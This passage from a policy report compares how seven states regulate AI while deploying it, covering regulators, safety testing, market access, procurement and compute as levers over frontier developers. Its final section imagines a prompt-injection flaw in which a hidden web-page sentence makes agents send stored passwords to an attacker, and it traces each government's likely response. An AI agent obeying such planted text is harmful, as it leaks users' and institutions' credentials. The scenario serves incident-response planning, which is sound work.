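Differences within a country are more informative than differences between countries. Singapore's banks will soon face AI guidelines that affect their standing with the regulator, while its furniture shops face a voluntary framework. Indian stockbrokers are responsible for the output of any AI tool they use, while officials in Telangana could drop a family from food aid without explaining a false match. The government was deploying and regulating AI at the same time in both settings, but only the financial firms had a regulator that already licensed and inspected them. In Brazil, telecoms operators and doctors also had such a regulator, while employers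 that screen job applicants by software did not.

A body that promotes AI does not always resist rules. Aryan (2026), in *Govt body plans legal framework for AI companies*, reported on 29 April that India's AI Governance and Economic Group, which the IT minister chairs, would press for a single legal framework covering developers of large language models and chatbots. This was six weeks before the minister publicly called for a law, and before the securities regulator warned about Mythos. Fear of AI-assisted cyberattacks may therefore have hastened India's change of mind without starting it. But the government's computer emergency team had issued its first warning that same month, so that fear may also have helped start the change.

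The hopeful prediction drawn from Collingridge was that governments would find faults in their own systems early and withdraw them. No such case stands out among the seven. The well-documented withdrawals are European, and outsiders forced each one. A Dutch court stopped SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud, in February 2020. That August, after days of protest, the British government dropped an algorithm that had set school-leavers' grades. The same month it dropped another that sorted visa applications, after campaigners sued.

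Writing rules while deploying AI seems to explain some of the haste. Vietnam's filing deadline passed before the portal opened, and Emirati AI agents went into use months before the law on them. These look like mistakes made under time pressure, and they are weak evidence of what kind of institution a state will end up with.

### Britain, South Korea and the EU

The test would be stronger with a country that wrote its rules first and deployed afterwards. None of the obvious candidates did.

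**Britain's** formal arrangements look much like Singapore's. Britain has no general AI law. In 2024 the governing party promised binding rules on the most powerful models, but none had passed by the end of 2025. Meanwhile, the government was pushing AI into public services, and in February 2025 it signed an agreement with Anthropic about using the company's models there. The AI Security Institute, which tests Anthropic's models, belongs to the same ministry that promotes AI.

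The British institute differs in scale and access. It started with £100 million, more than three times the grant for Singapore's Digital Trust Centre. In 2024 it tested versions of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before their release, jointly with its American counterpart. In September 2025 both companies described weaknesses in their safeguards that government testers had found and the companies had fixed. An institute with no legal powers can therefore bring about changes to a frontier product if it has enough engineers and the developers give it access.

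**South Korea** makes its own large models, though none leads the field, and its general AI law took effect on 22 January 2026. The law's English title in Stanford HAI's list of notable laws includes both the development of AI and "the Creation of a Foundation for Trust". Korean companies must tell users about generative AI and take extra care with "high-impact" systems. Large foreign providers must appoint a representative in the country. Developers of models trained with at least 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold, have safety duties. The science ministry both promotes the industry and enforces the law. The maximum fine is 30 million won (about $20,000), and the government said it would impose no fines for at least a year.

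Korea's enforcement is therefore more like Vietnam's than the EU's, with one ministry, a short preparation period and small penalties. Unlike Vietnam, Korea has a safety institute able to run a serious joint test with Singapore, and it regulates powerful models as well as their uses.

**The EU** came closest to putting rules first but has since moved away from that approach. It has postponed the AI Act's high-risk duties to December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as medical devices. Meanwhile, European hospitals and employers keep buying these systems. Takshashila Institution's *State of AI Governance, 2025* describes a Commission strategy to speed up adoption in ten industries and the public sector, with a preference for European suppliers. The Commission also supervises general-purpose models, so it too both promotes and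 regulates AI.

The Indian think tank found in 2025 that only three EU member states had named both kinds of national authority that the Act requires. It also concluded that "every major power chose innovation over accountability" that year, based partly on scoring the EU, the United States, China and India from 0 to 10 on five criteria, a method it admits is subjective. The finding about national authorities is stronger evidence because it is a simple count. Vietnam had a responsible ministry in place from the start, while much of the EU had a better law but had not yet appointed anyone to enforce it.

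### Income, politics, size and the missing laboratory

If concurrent building is nearly universal, other causes must explain why institutions differ.

Income explains little about which of the seven states have a general AI law. The three richest, Singapore, the UAE and Saudi Arabia, have none, while Vietnam, which is poorer than all the others except India, has one. Money matters more for testing, because engineers who can probe a frontier model are expensive, but it isn't sufficient. The Emirati government could easily afford an institute like Singapore's and has published no comparable tests.

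The political system explains more. Vietnam's National Assembly passed its law almost unanimously, while Brazil's bill has spent two years in a chamber where industry, artists and civil society all have allies. Elections, courts and a free press also make it more likely that someone will expose a faulty government system, as in the Dutch and British cases. But the political system doesn't determine whether a state legislates. The UAE and Saudi Arabia could have decreed an AI law in a few months but didn't, while South Korea, a democracy with contentious politics, passed one.

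A country's size affects its bargaining power with AI developers more than it affects its safety institutions. Meta had good reason to return to a market as large as Brazil's, but a developer that found Kazakhstan's rules inconvenient could more easily stay away.

The Vietnamese and Kazakh laws regulate uses of AI and barely mention the strongest models, probably because neither country has a frontier laboratory. Their officials have no local developer to consult or recruit from, whereas London has Google DeepMind. The EU is an exception, with rules for the most powerful models even though only one European developer, Mistral, is anywhere near making them. The EU's market of 450 million people gave it the confidence to regulate other countries' companies.

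Seven cases are too few to separate this many causes. The most likely explanation is that older regulators determine which sectors have rules with consequences, politics determines who can challenge the state, and the lack of a frontier laboratory explains the gap on frontier models.

### What other comparisons have found

Researchers have sorted overlapping groups of these states in different ways. Cai and Guan (2026), in *The Differentiated Global South*, a report from Fudan University in Shanghai, treat capability as the main cause. They place each country in one of three tiers by its infrastructure, research, capital, skills and institutions. They then judge what it wants from AI governance from its strategies, draft laws, budgets and partnerships, and combine its tier with these aims to get four types.

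The study classifies India, Brazil, the UAE and Saudi Arabia as "sovereignty-shaping" states, which try to write their own rules and build their own systems. India and Brazil mainly try to set agendas, while the Gulf states use capital and computing power. Singapore and Vietnam are "rule-balancing" states, which keep their options open through soft law and regional cooperation. The study doesn't cover Kazakhstan.

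Separating India and Brazil from the Gulf works well because the two groups deal differently with foreign developers. Grouping Vietnam with Singapore works badly. Cai and Guan wrote in July 2026 that Vietnam had no dedicated AI regulatory framework, although its AI law had been in force since March. Their capability data also don't predict which states legislate. In the government AI readiness index they use, Singapore ranks 7th, Saudi Arabia 15th, the UAE 19th, Brazil 22nd and India 27th. Vietnam, the only one of the six with an AI law, ranks 45th.

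The paper also acknowledges that it covers only about 22 of more than 150 economies, uses data from different years, relies on estimates for the capability tiers, and offers its types as a snapshot from around 2025. It was written for a forum at China's World AI Conference and presents Beijing's governance initiative favourably.

Egypt and South Africa offer some support for Pritchett and colleagues' warning that states can copy the form of institutions without their function. Egypt scored 100 out of 100 for policy capability in the readiness index but ranked 86th in the world for innovation. South Africa published a draft AI policy in April 2026 that proposed a council, an ethics committee, a regulator, an ombudsman, a safety institute and an insurance fund. The government soon withdrew it because it contained fake citations generated by AI.

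Bernhardt and colleagues asked whether states in ASEAN and BRICS are finding a "Third Way" between the American, European and Chinese models. They read the policy documents of Singapore, India, Brazil and Indonesia, approached about 200 people and interviewed 20, five for each country. Brazil's documents could be read as an attempt at a Third Way, but the Brazilian interviewees were much less convinced. One found it "very hard to imagine" anything wholly original from a country so dependent on foreign technology. The Indonesian interviewees agreed that their country wasn't pursuing a Third Way.

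The interviews suggest that the motives have more to do with investment and growth than with the experience of running AI systems. One interviewee said Singapore's governance is mainly about staying attractive to large foreign companies and keeping their trust. An Indian interviewee described "innovation before governance". Five people can't represent India, and the 180 who didn't take part might have answered differently. The study also came out a month before the Indian government decided it wanted a law. It cites a coming Indian AI regulator as an example of hard law, though the government hasn't yet published even its consultation paper.

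Counting laws is simpler but less informative. Using records from Digital Policy Alert, Stanford HAI found that between 2016 and 2025 the United States passed 25 AI-related laws, South Korea 17, Brazil three and India one. Saudi Arabia does not appear among the countries that passed any. The data cover only the G20, which excludes the UAE, Singapore, Vietnam and Kazakhstan. A large law with several AI provisions counts once, and Stanford HAI warns that one major law can matter more than dozens of narrow ones.

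China's total is also one, although the Takshashila Institution calls the government's 2023 measures on generative AI the backbone of regulation there. The count covers bills that legislatures passed, so it misses rules made by ministries, regulators and courts, which are most of the binding rules in India and Brazil.

### Which levers work on frontier developers

A state without a frontier laboratory has five main ways to influence the companies that have one. Market access has visibly changed developers' conduct the most, followed by testing and then convening. Procurement and hosting compute have no recorded effect on safety.

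States can use **market access** as leverage by threatening a product's place in the country. Brazil has the best record of this, because of its data authority's 2024 order to Meta. Similarly, in February 2025, South Korea's privacy regulator had the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek removed from app stores for about two months, until the company changed how it handled data. Both regulators had an existing law, a specific breach and a company that wanted to come back. India had a bigger market but a weaker legal basis when it briefly demanded, in March 2024, that developers seek permission to release models.

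Brazil may soon have another way to regulate several AI developers. The Rio Times' *Brazil's Lower House Passes Big Tech Bill* (2026) reports that a bill now before the Senate could put Meta, Amazon, Apple, Alphabet and Microsoft under special antitrust rules. The bill's aim is competition, and the companies named don't include OpenAI or Anthropic. Caldero (2026) explains in *Brazil's AI Bill and News Copyright* that the pending AI bill would instead add a cost to operating in Brazil by making developers pay rights holders.

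**Testing** ranks second because of Britain's results. Of the seven states, only Singapore has used it seriously. Its joint exercises have produced better methods and reusable test software, but no developer has publicly credited them with a change to a product. To match Britain's record, Singapore would need more staff and early access to models, which it has a better chance of getting than the other six.

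**Convening** international meetings has had a weaker effect. India's New Delhi commitments have at most encouraged work that some companies had already begun, and the Singapore Consensus has had even less visible influence.

**Procurement** is the most neglected policy tool. A government buying AI for 50 ministries could write conditions into the contract without passing a law. The developer might have to report a serious flaw within 24 hours, keep the previous version of the model running for 90 days, and let the buyer's experts test each update. Cai and Guan recommend contract terms that prevent lock-in and say that states with little capacity need technology that is "usable, maintainable, and exitable". The UAE could start with its 17 FedAI partners, and India with its planned list of approved suppliers. Singapore's financial regulator already uses this idea indirectly, because banks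 that must answer for a supplier's AI will demand more from the supplier. Governments with small budgets would have little bargaining power on their own, but several could agree on the same clauses.

**Hosting compute** gives the UAE and Saudi Arabia more bargaining power than any summit could, but so far they have used it to get chips. If either state used that power to secure a requirement to report accidents, hosting compute would quickly move up the ranking.

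### A dangerous flaw in a foreign model

Suppose on a Monday in 2027, engineers at an American developer find that a sentence hidden in a web page makes agents built on their model send stored passwords to the page's author. Banks, ministries and millions of people in all seven states use the model. The developer expects to fix its servers by Friday and keeps quiet until then so attackers don't learn the trick.

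None of the seven states requires a developer to report a flaw that hasn't yet hurt anyone. California's frontier AI law gives large developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, and the EU requires makers of the most powerful models to report serious incidents to the Commission. A flaw alone might not count as an incident under either law. The seven governments would therefore probably learn of a flaw from a security researcher, a friendly government or victims in their own countries.

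| State | Likeliest official warning | Lawful steps in the first week |
|---|---|---|
| UAE | A supplier to the federal AI platform | The Cabinet takes federal bodies off the model; the telecoms regulator blocks access |
| Saudi Arabia | Companies' reports of data leaks, due within 72 hours | The cybersecurity authority instructs public bodies and critical infrastructure; SDAIA investigates leaks |
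| Singapore | A bank, a company or the safety institute | The cybersecurity commissioner orders fixes; MAS directs banks; the data regulator orders firms to stop processing |
| India | Reports of cyber incidents, due within six hours | The computer emergency team issues binding directions; the Reserve Bank orders checks; the government blocks the service |
| Brazil | Companies' reports of data leaks, due within three working days | The data authority suspends processing, with daily fines; a judge blocks the service |
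| Vietnam | The provider, within 72 hours of an urgent serious incident | The science ministry suspends affected systems; internet providers block access |
| Kazakhstan | Companies' reports of data leaks | The AI ministry presses owners to suspend systems; the authorities restrict access |

India would probably get the earliest official warning. Since 2022 its computer emergency team has required organisations to report cyber incidents, including attacks on AI systems, within six hours. If a bank in Mumbai noticed strange logins on Tuesday morning, the team would know by the afternoon. By Wednesday it could tell every organisation to cut the model off from stored passwords. The speed of the Reserve Bank's order in June suggests that the bank could follow within days. Singapore has the widest choice of limited measures, since it could require one company to repair its agent without affecting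 anyone else's.

All seven can cut off a service, and several have done something similar. India banned TikTok and 58 other Chinese apps in June 2020. A Brazilian Supreme Court judge blocked X for more than five weeks in 2024. Vietnam's science ministry told telecoms companies to block Telegram in May 2025, and Kazakhstan shut down the internet across the country during unrest in January 2022. But blocking a chatbot's website would do little about this flaw, because the dangerous agents run inside the software of banks and ministries and reach the model through cloud services. Blocking those connections would stop the attack, but it would also stop everything else that depends on them.

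Before switching agents off, officials would have to find them. Vietnam's portal would help if the providers' dossiers name the underlying model. In most of the other states, officials would have to ask ministries what they use. Each office would then need a way to work without the agent. India's draft rules for courts would require a plan for this.

The US government might act before any of the seven states. If the Commerce Department cut off foreign users on the Wednesday, as it did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, ministries in all seven would lose the model. This would protect them from the flaw, quite possibly before they knew about it.

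An open-weight model would have the opposite problem, because nobody could switch it off from abroad and the developer's repair on Friday would fix only the developer's own servers. A ministry that ran the model on its own machines would have to find every copy, install the corrected version and check that its agents still worked. The hidden sentence would keep working until the ministry had finished.
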